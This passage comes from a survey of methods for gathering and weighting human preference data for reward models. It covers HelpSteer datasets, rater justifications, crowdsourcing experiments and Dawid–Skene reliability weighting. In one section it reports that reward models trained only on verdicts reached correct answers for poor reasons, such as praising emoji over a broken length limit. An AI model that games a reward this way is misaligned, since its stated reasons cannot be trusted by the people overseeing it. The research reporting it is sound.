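| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. For another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2%. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

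Thirteen workers gave the ratings and apparently another 13 made the comparisons, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. The researchers also checked one worker's comparison against the majority of three others, giving half a point if only one side had called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same scoring applied to the table above gives 63.1%, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The format may still have had some effect, because the verdicts of two groups should match each other more closely than one person's verdict matches a group's.

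NVIDIA's raters saw both responses together, scored each one and stated a preference themselves. Their judgments were far more consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the preference. This figure may overstate their consistency, because they had just written down their scores and may have felt bound by them. A cleaner test would have the same people rate responses on one day and compare them on another.

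Bansal and colleagues also found that which of two trained models looks better can depend on whether evaluators rate responses or compare them. They trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the responses one at a time, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A developer who evaluates models only through comparisons may therefore overestimate the benefit of training on comparisons.

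### Why learning to write justifications did not help

The model that learned to imitate the raters' justifications scored 88.1, less than any of the models that learned only from ratings or choices. It read a prompt and two responses, wrote an explanation in the style of the raters and then named the better response. The team varied this set-up in four ways:

- Training on one justification per task instead of up to three lowered the score to 86.1.
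- Leaving out a second copy of each task with the two responses swapped lowered it to 86.8.
- Keeping only the sentence that named the winner, without the rest of the explanation, raised it slightly to 88.4.
- Keeping only the choice itself raised it to 90.0.

The last result is the fairest test of the justifications, because the model still read both responses together and answered in text. Learning to write the explanations lowered its score by 1.9 points. The text format also seems to have lowered the score, since a conventional reward model that learned only which response won, without preference strength, scored 91.5.

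On the harder chat comparisons, which most resemble what the raters had judged, the model that wrote justifications scored 82.2 to the choice-only model's 80.0. It did much worse on mathematics and code, scoring 84.9 to 90.9, and that category alone accounts for 1.5 points of its 1.9-point overall deficit. The raters had judged general requests, and the way they explained a preference between two travel plans may not help much in finding an error in a proof.

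The training method may also be a cause. The model learned to reproduce justifications of roughly 100 words, in which only a word or two determines the verdict, so training gave as much weight to copying a rater's phrasing as to reaching the right conclusion. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may find the reasons for a preference more effectively on its own than by learning from people's explanations, but they caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and had given raters little guidance on how to write.

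The justifications may still have been useful. All the raters wrote them, so the experiment could not test whether having to give reasons made their choices more careful. The team could also use the texts to check what raters said they cared about. An AI model classified 77.5% of them as discussing helpfulness and 61.4% as discussing correctness, but only 5.9% as mentioning matters of style such as friendliness or humour. Raters could have been swayed by a friendly tone without mentioning it, though.

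### HelpSteer3: more raters, more languages, shorter reasons

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was more than four times as large, with 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Almost half of the tasks were general requests. The rest covered science and engineering, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 languages other than English, most commonly Chinese. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science tasks, experience as software engineers for the code, and fluency in the language for the non-English conversations.

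The team kept the trimming and filtering procedure and reports a kappa of 0.890 after it. Raters now explained their preference in only one or two sentences, starting with a set phrase, and wrote a longer explanation of 50 to 250 words for each response's helpfulness score. The new guidelines also linked preference strength to those scores. "Slightly better" required a difference of at most one point in helpfulness, "better" one or two points, and "much better" at least two. This link makes the data more consistent, but agreement between ratings and preferences no longer shows that people judge the same way in both formats.

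By then RewardBench had lost most of its value because the best reward models scored above 95% and some tasks contained clues to the correct answer. In the mathematics tasks, for example, correct and incorrect solutions had differently formatted final answers. The team switched to two harder tests. RM-Bench pairs a good response with a version that contains a small error, and JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify which of two responses to a difficult question is correct.

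| Reward model's training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English tasks | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| HelpSteer3, all tasks | 78.5 | 68.9 | not tested |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 | not tested |

The reward model trained on all the tasks did worse on both tests than the one trained only on the English tasks. The English and other-language parts of the dataset seem to have trained models to weigh style differently. When the correct response stayed short but the incorrect one became longer, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the other-language model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

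Yet the English reward model was much better for training a chatbot. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 62.4 on Arena Hard before training, 87.0 after training with the English model and 69.8 after training with the other, which had scored higher on RM-Bench. Arena Hard's AI judge may score long answers more highly, as the English model does, and the best English run lasted 430 training steps, compared with 90 for the other. Even so, a higher score on a reward-model test is not enough to show that a rating procedure leads to a better product.

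The code tasks show how the instructions to raters affect what a reward model learns. A model trained only on these tasks scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, lower than the models trained on the other English tasks. The raters had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, but JudgeBench measures only correctness.

### Using written feedback to improve a response

A justification can also tell a model what to change. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the longer explanations for this purpose, with a pool of more than 7,000 raters from over 80 countries. Three to five people wrote feedback on each response. The team kept the feedback from the three whose helpfulness judgments agreed most, because outliers in the early data it inspected usually seemed mistaken. It kept the three texts separate, since people who gave the same score often noticed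 different problems.

A separate group then edited the responses according to the feedback. Some editors ignored it and changed what they personally disliked, so the team had those tasks redone and kept the poor edits as examples of what a model should avoid. The team used this material to train one model to write feedback and another to edit. When a chatbot answers a prompt, the first model writes feedback on the answer and the second revises it.

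To test whether the feedback mattered, the team trained another editor on the same edits without the feedback. On Arena Hard, the editor with feedback scored 86.4 and the one without scored 84.5, compared with 85.0 for the unedited answers. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the editor without feedback scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with hard tasks but not with simple ones. The scores fit that conclusion, but the evidence for the benefit is thin because the margins of error on Arena Hard, about 1.5 points either way, overlap.

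The full system, which generated many answers and critiques for each prompt and chose among the results, scored 92.7 on Arena Hard in March 2025. In a small check, human judges rated 16 of 44 answers better than the original chatbot's, 21 about the same and 7 worse.

### Reward models that reason before they score

By 2025 developers could also get written explanations from a reward model by letting it reason in its own words and rewarding it for reaching the right verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes such models, which write an analysis of each response and then predict the helpfulness scores and the preference. Their reward falls in proportion to how far these predictions are from the human figures, and does not depend on the raters' written reasons.

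The best of these models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best conventional ones. Averaging 32 attempts raised the figures to 85.5% and 78.6%. Each judgment took over 100 times as much computation, which is a drawback when training chatbots. The method also depended on starting from a model that could already reason well. Starting from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had not been trained to reason, it reached only 72.5% and 53.4%.

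A model rewarded only for its verdict may reach that verdict for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an example from the HelpSteer3 data. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred the second response partly because the first broke the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response, but praised it for using emoji and stating the limit in a heading.

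The Qwen team therefore put the human reasons into the reward. GPT-5 split each rater's explanation into separate, concrete points and discarded vague ones. The reward model had to list its own reasons before its verdict, and another AI model matched them one to one with the human points. The reward was

R = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × match score

The match score is higher when the model finds more of the human points and puts them near the top of its list. Suppose the rater made four points, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third. Adding these and dividing by the rater's four points gives a match score of (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matching reasons had come first and second, the score would have been (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. If the model's verdict is wrong, the score is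 zero regardless of its reasons.

In a controlled comparison, the team trained the same models in the same way but rewarded some only for the verdict. Adding the human reasons to the reward raised the average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 76.8% to 82.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters and from 80.3% to 84.6% for one with 30 billion. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own analysis.

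Rewarding only the verdict also made the reasons worse. The model found 25% of the human points before training, 21% after training on the verdict alone, and 37% after training with the combined reward. After verdict-only training, 62% of its reasons praised the winner without comparing it to the loser, up from 18%. *R-Align* (2026) reports the same pattern in another experiment on HelpSteer3. Rewarding only the verdict raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of cases in which both verdict and reasons were sound fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. A reward that also required sound reasons raised that share to 54.0%.

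These results differ from those of 2024, when the model had to imitate the raters' wording. The later models only had to find the same faults. The benefit also extended to a chatbot that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained with their reward models. On a newer version of Arena Hard, the chatbot scored 69.1% for creative writing when trained with the combined reward and 62.0% with the verdict-only reward. On hard prompts it scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

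The comparison shows that human reasons add useful information to human choices, but it doesn't show that the reasons had to come from people. The Qwen team argues that AI-written reasons would be a poor substitute, because even the best models found only about 40% of the human points. But any AI reason the rater did not mention counted as a miss, even if it was sound. To settle this, the team would have needed a third reward model, trained on reasons that a strong AI model had written for the same human choices.

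## Experiments that asked raters to give reasons

NVIDIA's data can't show whether having to explain a choice improves it. Several experiments on crowdsourcing sites come closer to testing this, because the researchers asked some participants to explain their answers and others only to answer. The participants mostly judged web pages and single sentences, not chatbot responses. For most questions, the researchers had an answer they treated as correct, so they could count mistakes instead of relying on agreement.

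### Quoting the evidence

For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Each worker read what the searcher wanted, such as information on adopting a dog, and rated a page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task, workers gave only the rating. In the other, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. Both versions paid five cents.

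Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version. The researchers compared the ratings with existing judgments from TREC, a programme for evaluating search engines. As a check, one of the researchers judged 200 of the pages without seeing TREC's judgments and matched them 95% of the time.

The same team published a longer analysis, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, which adds the results of majority voting. The table counts only whether workers called a page relevant or not, and its last column is a version of kappa for more than two raters:

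| Task | One worker correct | Majority of five correct | Kappa among workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Rating and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

The researchers got these gains without using the excerpts. The majority vote of three workers who had to supply an excerpt was almost 90% accurate, which was better than the majority vote of five workers who did not have to.

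The 15-point gain for single workers may be too high. Five independent raters who are each right 65% of the time should reach about 76% by majority vote, and they would each need to be right about 70% of the time to reach the 84% in the table. The eight-point gain after voting is probably a safer estimate.

Finding an excerpt added little time for people who were used to the task. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks eventually averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without. They were 8% of the workers but did about half the work. They also needed more practice to reach their usual speed when they had to find an excerpt. In an earlier study that Kutlu and colleagues cite, trusted annotators took twice as long when they also had to mark the phrases that showed whether a film review was positive.

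### Closer reading or different workers?

McDonnell and colleagues suggest that the requirement helped because workers had to read the page and think about it to find a supporting passage. They add that it may also deter careless work, because finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes about as much effort as answering honestly, and a false passage is easy to spot.

One result fits the second explanation. When Kutlu and colleagues replaced majority voting with a method that gives more weight to workers who seem more accurate, accuracy rose from 84% to 86% for ratings alone but stayed at 92% for ratings with excerpts. They take this as a sign that the excerpt task had already kept out some poor answers.

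The evidence that supplying an excerpt makes raters read more closely is weaker. Experienced workers spent almost the same time on the task with or without this requirement, but they were right much more often with it. The researchers suggest that people form a reason anyway and the requirement only makes them state it, but that would not explain why their accuracy rose.

The two versions may have attracted different workers. Workers chose their own tasks, and the excerpt version looked like more work for the same money, so anyone hoping to click through quickly had a reason to avoid it. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that equal pay could have had this effect. After losing some of their data, they used the remaining 43% to check whether experience explained the gain. The excerpt version raised accuracy from 61.5% to 74.7% among less experienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced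 ones, so experience doesn't explain the result, though diligence still could. A developer who recruits openly benefits either way, but one who has already screened and assigned its raters might see a much smaller gain.

Workers could also have decided first and looked for a quotation afterwards. Kutlu and colleagues report that *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) found no gain in accuracy from justifications alone when workers labelled images. Those workers explained labels they had already given, and only where others disagreed, so the request came too late to make them look more closely the first time. They also wrote in their own words instead of choosing a quotation, which is another possible explanation for the result.

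An excerpt can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the useful part may be elsewhere. Workers who judged a page irrelevant copied whatever they found there, such as an error message or placeholder Latin, and some just typed "N/A". Someone rating a chatbot's response would have the same difficulty if the problem was something the response left out.

### Using the excerpts to catch mistakes

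The team then tested whether the excerpts could help combine the ratings. Its more successful method works as follows:

1. For each page, score how similar the text of every pair of excerpts is, from 0 to 1.
2. Take the highest score and round it down to the nearest tenth.
3. Keep only workers whose excerpt is at least that similar to someone else's, and combine their ratings.

If the two most similar excerpts have a similarity score of 0.67, the threshold is 0.6, so the method drops a worker whose excerpt scores only 0.4 with its closest match. Dropping such workers raised the accuracy of five workers' combined ratings from 92% to 96%.

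Unlike HelpSteer's filters, this method ignores the ratings themselves, so two workers who quote the same passage but disagree about the page both stay. For pages made up mostly of images, workers could type a set sentence stating that the text had not helped, and they did so about 10% of the time. If two workers typed this sentence, their "excerpts" matched perfectly, so the method would drop everyone who had quoted the page. The same filtering lowered accuracy in the team's next study, *Crowd vs. expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018). The 2020 analysis suggests that differences between the studies might explain this, but describes the results so far as mixed.

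Excerpts also help a reviewer check a rating. In a third version of the task, a second worker saw the first worker's rating and excerpt, confirmed or changed the rating, and explained why. One worker had rated a page "definitely not relevant" while quoting a passage that offered dogs for adoption, and the reviewer corrected the rating.

One worker and one reviewer were right 85% of the time, about as often as five workers who gave only ratings. With four reviewers, accuracy rose to 96%. The researchers report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. These results seem to describe the four reviewers' combined verdict, because a single reviewer who did so well would have reached 96% alone. The reviewers agreed with one another more than other workers did, with a kappa of 0.85, but they had all seen the same first answer. The researchers did not test reviewers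 who saw the rating without the excerpt, so the experiment doesn't show how much the excerpt contributed.

Reasons can also help people who use a dataset later. In a pilot study, the researchers and their workers agreed with each other but not with TREC's judgments on a different set of pages. The researchers never found out why, because TREC's assessors had recorded only their verdicts.

### Reading an opposing argument

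Argument might correct a mistake that most raters make, because one person who is right can persuade the others. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this on the task of judging whether a sentence shows that a person has lived in a place. The task's official rules are not obvious. For example, a president counts as having lived in the country they led, but someone who works in a city does not count as having lived there.

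In one experiment, 51 workers only answered the questions. Another 116 answered, wrote a justification, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their minds. Workers in the first group were right 59% of the time. Those in the second were right 66% of the time before reading the opposing argument and 71% afterwards.

Drapeau and colleagues attribute the first seven points to workers justifying their answers. But from the second question on, workers had already read arguments about earlier questions, which may have taught them the rules. They could also earn bonuses for good arguments and correct final answers. Similar shares of both groups dropped out, but the researchers could not rule out that more careful people stayed in the group that had to write.

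The choice of sentences is a bigger problem. The researchers picked 20 difficult ones, and the correct answer to all 20 was that the person had lived there. A worker who always said yes would have scored 100%, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have looked like better judgment. The experiment cannot show whether writing or reading arguments also helps people reject false claims.

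Arguments can also persuade workers to choose wrong answers. In an early version, almost as many workers switched away from a correct answer because of a bad argument as switched to one because of a good argument. Workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers, but the changes that followed the researchers' arguments were no more likely to be corrections.

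The team therefore looked for workers who could tell good arguments from bad. It kept those whose explanations on test questions scored as more complex on a readability formula. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they read opposing arguments.

The complete system asked for justifications and showed opposing arguments only where needed. With this filter, it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 64% for the best method of combining plain answers at the same cost. Plain answers never got above 65%, however many workers the team added, because the majority was wrong on too many questions. Without the filter, the system did no better than plain answers at a budget of 30 cents per question. It also took workers longer, a median of 25 minutes instead of 15 for 20 sentences.

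### Arguing in a live chat

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) paired workers who disagreed and let them argue in a chat window, so that they could respond to each other's particular mistakes, which isn't possible with a single written argument. They first trained the workers to recognise good arguments and gave each rule a short name so that workers could cite it. Only workers who passed a test took part. The team had also tried selecting workers by the complexity of their explanations, as in MicroTalk, but this did not improve worker quality.

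Most of the sentences came from MicroTalk. Live discussion raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading a single written argument. The groups were small, with 38 workers in the chats and 12 in the comparison group. Chats also took much longer, averaging 225 seconds of a worker's time, including waiting for the other person, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering.

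Chen and colleagues also tried a word puzzle with too many possible answers for a justification written in advance to refute every alternative. In an easy example, workers chose which of "business", "card" and "knot" was related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". "Card" is right, since businesses are corporations and a knot is a unit of speed. Twelve workers discussed seven harder puzzles, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% (83 of 84 answers). The experiment had no comparison group, and workers earned a bonus for ending a discussion with the right answer. People can also recognise the right answer to such puzzles fairly easily once someone explains it, which is not true of many questions about chatbot responses.

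The researchers read the transcripts to see why workers had changed their minds about the sentences. In 79% of cases an argument about the question had convinced them, and in 18% they had learned something about the rules. Workers who had discussed earlier questions did slightly better when they later answered new ones alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Which disagreements discussion can settle

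*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of task with a more subjective one, deciding whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The 316 workers first answered alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each case in two rounds of text chat, and then each member privately chose a final answer. Members could also declare the case irresolvable.

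Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion. One group, of 26 people, saw how others had voted, and the other, of 24, did not. Neither improved measurably on the sentences with known answers, but the workers who held discussions did. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that exchanging reasons helps more than just reconsidering an answer.

The 308 groups that remained active were less likely to reach agreement if their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the fitted model, the odds of agreement when everyone in a group blamed taste were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did, and for each of the other two causes they were about a quarter. But members named the cause after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree.

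Disputes about sarcasm were not significantly harder to settle than disputes about where someone had lived, so people can apparently agree on a question that may have no right answer. Groups whose members all wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. Perhaps successful discussions often involved a well-informed member explaining the case to the others.

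Discussion also creates pressure to conform. When groups split two to one, the majority's answer prevailed about half the time, and Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. The evidence is weak because the other half includes unresolved cases as well as those in which the minority won. Workers also had a financial reason to agree, because they earned a 50-cent bonus for each case in which the whole group voted for the correct answer.

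If raters are reporting their own preferences, a discussion can remove a minority view before anyone records it. A developer can avoid this by collecting independent answers before the discussion, as Schaekermann and colleagues did, and keeping them alongside the final answers.

The procedure was also demanding. It consisted of four sessions of about 15 minutes each, starting an hour apart. Workers who completed all four received $6, but about 22% of workers dropped out.

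### From web pages to chatbot responses

Few published experiments, even in 2025 and 2026, appear to have required reasons from some raters of chatbot responses but not from others. The crowdsourcing studies are so far the best available evidence for this reason, but they measured label accuracy, and none trained a reward model on the results.

Chen and colleagues advise that someone labelling data to train a model may do better to collect more labels and accept some errors. They would reserve argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. If written reasons double the time per comparison, raters produce half as many labels in the same time, and the gain in accuracy has to make up for the loss. A much smaller gain would justify a short quotation that takes two extra seconds.

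AI can also help raters give reasons. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The models of 2024 are now well out of date, but the experiment showed early on that a critique could be useful even if a person had not found every fault it listed.

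AI help also weakens one argument for requiring reasons. McDonnell and colleagues expected the requirement to deter careless workers because inventing a plausible reason took as much effort as doing the task, but a rater can now get one from a chatbot in seconds.

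## Weighting raters by how reliable they appear

Majority voting gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. HelpSteer's filters drop a score that differs from the others on the same task, regardless of whether the rater who gave it is usually right. Reliability weighting uses each rater's whole record to give more influence to those whose judgments seem more accurate or consistent. But it is hard to tell which raters are accurate without an answer key.

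### Estimating the labels and the raters together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the standard method for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. They treat the true label of each item as unknown and give every rater an error table. The table has a row for each possible true label and a column for each label the rater might give, and its entries are the probabilities of each combination. The method works as follows:

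1. Start with a guess at the labels, such as the majority labels.
2. Fill in each rater's error table by comparing the rater's answers with the current labels, and count how common each label is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of every possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers response A, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. Assume that the raters err independently and that A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes. The first rater's vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each of the other votes multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so together they multiply them by 2.25. The odds in favour of A are therefore 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. When the method next updates the error tables,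 it credits the first rater with 0.8 of a correct answer on this item and the others with 0.2 each.

The method can work out these accuracies from the pattern of agreement alone. Suppose the same three people judge 100 comparisons and their answers split exactly as their accuracies predict:

| Who disagreed with the other two | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 34 |
| The 90% rater | 18 |
| The first 60% rater | 24 |
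| The second 60% rater | 24 |

The two weaker raters agree with each other on 52 comparisons, but each agrees with the strong rater on 58. Measured against the majority labels, the strong rater seems to be right 82% of the time and the others 76%. At first the method still sides with the weaker pair when they outvote the strong rater, but after about five rounds it starts to side with the strong rater instead. Its accuracy estimates eventually settle at 90%, 60% and 60%, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of their algorithm as "slow but sure". The final labels follow the strong rater every time, so 90% of them are right, compared with 79% of the majority labels.

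A full error table can also correct for bias. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two labels, where the first is right for 20% of items and the second for 80%. Two raters choose the first label and one chooses the second. If the first label is right, the probabilities of their individual answers are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If the second is right, they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying the three probabilities by the label's frequency gives 0.00975 for the first label and 0.0768 for the second, so the outvoted rater is right with probability 0.89. The difference in frequency explains part of this result, since the probability would be 0.66 if the labels were equally common.

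If a rater gives the first label 90% of the time whatever the correct label is, both rows of their table are the same, so their answers cancel out of the calculation. But a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, because the method can reverse their answers.

That ability creates an ambiguity. In the example with 100 comparisons, accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would explain the votes equally well if every label were reversed. The method therefore has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that too many hostile raters would make it impossible to separate "the truth from the lies".

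Raters who have given few ratings cause another problem. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that the original algorithm often produces error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software starts each row of a rater's table with the equivalent of about eight earlier ratings, 60% of them correct, so a few answers can't make a rater look perfect or useless.

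### Training chatbots on the new labels

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels lead to a better chatbot. They converted each judgment into a vote for one response, a vote for the other or a tie, and ran the Dawid–Skene method on the votes. They then dropped the comparisons whose most probable label was a tie and trained on the rest.

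They also made contested comparisons count for less in training. Each rater gets a reliability score, the average of the three entries in the error table where the answer matches the true label. For each comparison, the team adds up the scores of the raters on each side, ignoring ties, and calculates

consistency = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the split, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides have equal weight. The comparison's weight in training is ½ × (tanh(consistency) + 1). With four equally reliable raters, this formula gives a weight of 0.88 to a unanimous vote, 0.59 to a 3–1 vote and 0.50 to a 2–2 split.

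The second step uses reliability differently from the first. In the earlier example, the 90% rater outvotes two 60% raters when the method chooses the label. In the consistency formula, that rater scores 0.9 and the other two score a combined 1.2, so the comparison gets a weight of only 0.51. The 90% rater can therefore decide the label, but the comparison has relatively little effect on the chatbot's training.

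The team used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 data. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each judged four times, and 227 raters, some of them experts in the subject. The HelpSteer2 data has 11,824 pairs. The team trained two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. The baseline gave every rater an equal vote. AI judges then scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard.

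Of the 36 results, 32 improved and 4 got worse. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and 10 of those came from SimPO, where the average gain was 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 for DPO and IPO. Some of the largest gains recovered performance that had been lost in training. Llama scored 36.9 on Arena Hard before this training, 6.1 after ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 and 26.1 with the new method, so it still did better on this benchmark without the training.

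Tests with Llama, MultiPref and DPO show how much each step contributed:

| How the team prepared the data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal votes, without low-confidence judgments | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Equal votes, contested comparisons count for less | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Dawid–Skene labels | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Dawid–Skene labels, contested comparisons count for less | 38.3 | 46.6 |

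Most of the benefit came from the Dawid–Skene labels. But besides weighting raters by their estimated reliability, the method called far more comparisons ties than equal voting did. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, that left 7,424 comparisons for training instead of 9,177. Huang and colleagues present shorter training times as another advantage of their method, but the 19% saving is what one would expect from 19% fewer examples.

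The gains could therefore come from dropping contested comparisons, which also helped NVIDIA, rather than from knowing which raters to trust. The researchers tried to rule this out by removing judgments that raters had marked as "not confident" or "random guess". This removed only 4% of judgments but still achieved more than half of the full method's gain on Arena Hard. A fairer test would have weighted all raters equally and dropped the 3,037 most evenly split comparisons.

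The HelpSteer2 results raise the same doubt. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first on a task as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. Scoring habits differed between positions, which they take as evidence that the positions carry useful information. But each position combines many people, so an improvement on this dataset can't show that the method identified the reliable raters.

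Even with real identities, the reliability scores need careful reading. On MultiPref they averaged 0.65, and most were between 0.5 and 0.8. A rater who always picks the better response but never calls a tie would score 0.67, because one of the three entries in the average would be zero. Most of the lowest scores belonged to people who had judged very few comparisons.

### Simulated crowds and single judgments

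An earlier paper, *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), avoided some of these problems by using simulated raters whose accuracy the researchers had set. The raters compared short clips of simulated robots learning to walk or run. Most of the raters made mistakes 15% to 40% of the time.

The team used a faster method, the spectral meta-learner, instead of Dawid–Skene. It measures how strongly each pair of raters' votes vary together and takes one weight per rater from the leading eigenvector of the resulting covariance matrix. In the three-rater example, the ideal weights would be proportional to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so the strong rater would again outvote the other two.

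Chhan and colleagues created 300 random crowds, 100 each with 7, 11 and 15 members. Weighted votes had a lower error rate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. The advantage grew as the raters became more unequal in reliability. The team then trained robots on the votes of two crowds. In one, weighting cut the error rate by about four points, and robots trained on the weighted votes moved better on all three tasks. On two of those tasks, they did almost as well as robots trained on perfect labels. In the other crowd, the two kinds of vote were about equally accurate, and weighting made little difference to the robots' performance.

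The method should work best when raters err independently and each rater judges every pair, as the simulated raters did. Real raters share misconceptions, and few projects can afford 15 judgments per comparison.

A developer with only one judgment per comparison can build reliability into the reward model instead. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a number β for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate it together with the scores. An older model, Crowd-BT, does this in a different way. With d for the better response's score minus the other's, and σ(x) again standing for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the probability that a rater picks the better response is

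- Crowd-BT: β × σ(d) + (1 − β) × σ(−d)
- Shejole and colleagues: σ(β × d)

In Crowd-BT, a rater with β = 0.8 reverses one judgment in five, no matter how easy the comparison is. When d is 4, this rater picks the better response 79% of the time, compared with 98% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry rater. In the newer model, a rater with β = 0.5 is right 88% of the time when d is 4 and 62% when d is 1, so an unreliable rater makes mistakes mostly on close comparisons. That seems closer to how people behave. Unlike the newer method, Crowd-BT also needs some questions with known answers to get started.

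Shejole and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, especially with many random or hostile raters. But both models estimate a separate score for each item in a fixed set, and a chatbot's response to a prompt may appear in only one comparison. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) replaces the separate scores with a learned reward function, though for sequences of actions rather than chatbot responses.

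For datasets that don't identify their raters, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes estimating the reliability of each comparison instead. If each comparison's weight were unconstrained, training could lower the weight of any label the model failed to predict. The method therefore assumes that most labels are reliable and uses a penalty to limit low weights to the minority that don't fit.

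### Asking the same question twice

All these methods judge raters by how well they agree with others or with a model. A developer can also check whether each rater's own ratings are consistent.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and facts about themselves, then compared a response that used those facts with one that did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

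If each person has a usual favourite and picks it with the same probability each time, 68% agreement means that they pick it about 80% of the time. The true figure may be a little higher, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. The sample is small, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the "much better" judgments to train and test their reward model, which left 291 of 673 pairs with a preference. Dawid–Skene would not have helped, because each participant judged a response to their own question, so there were no other raters to compare them with.

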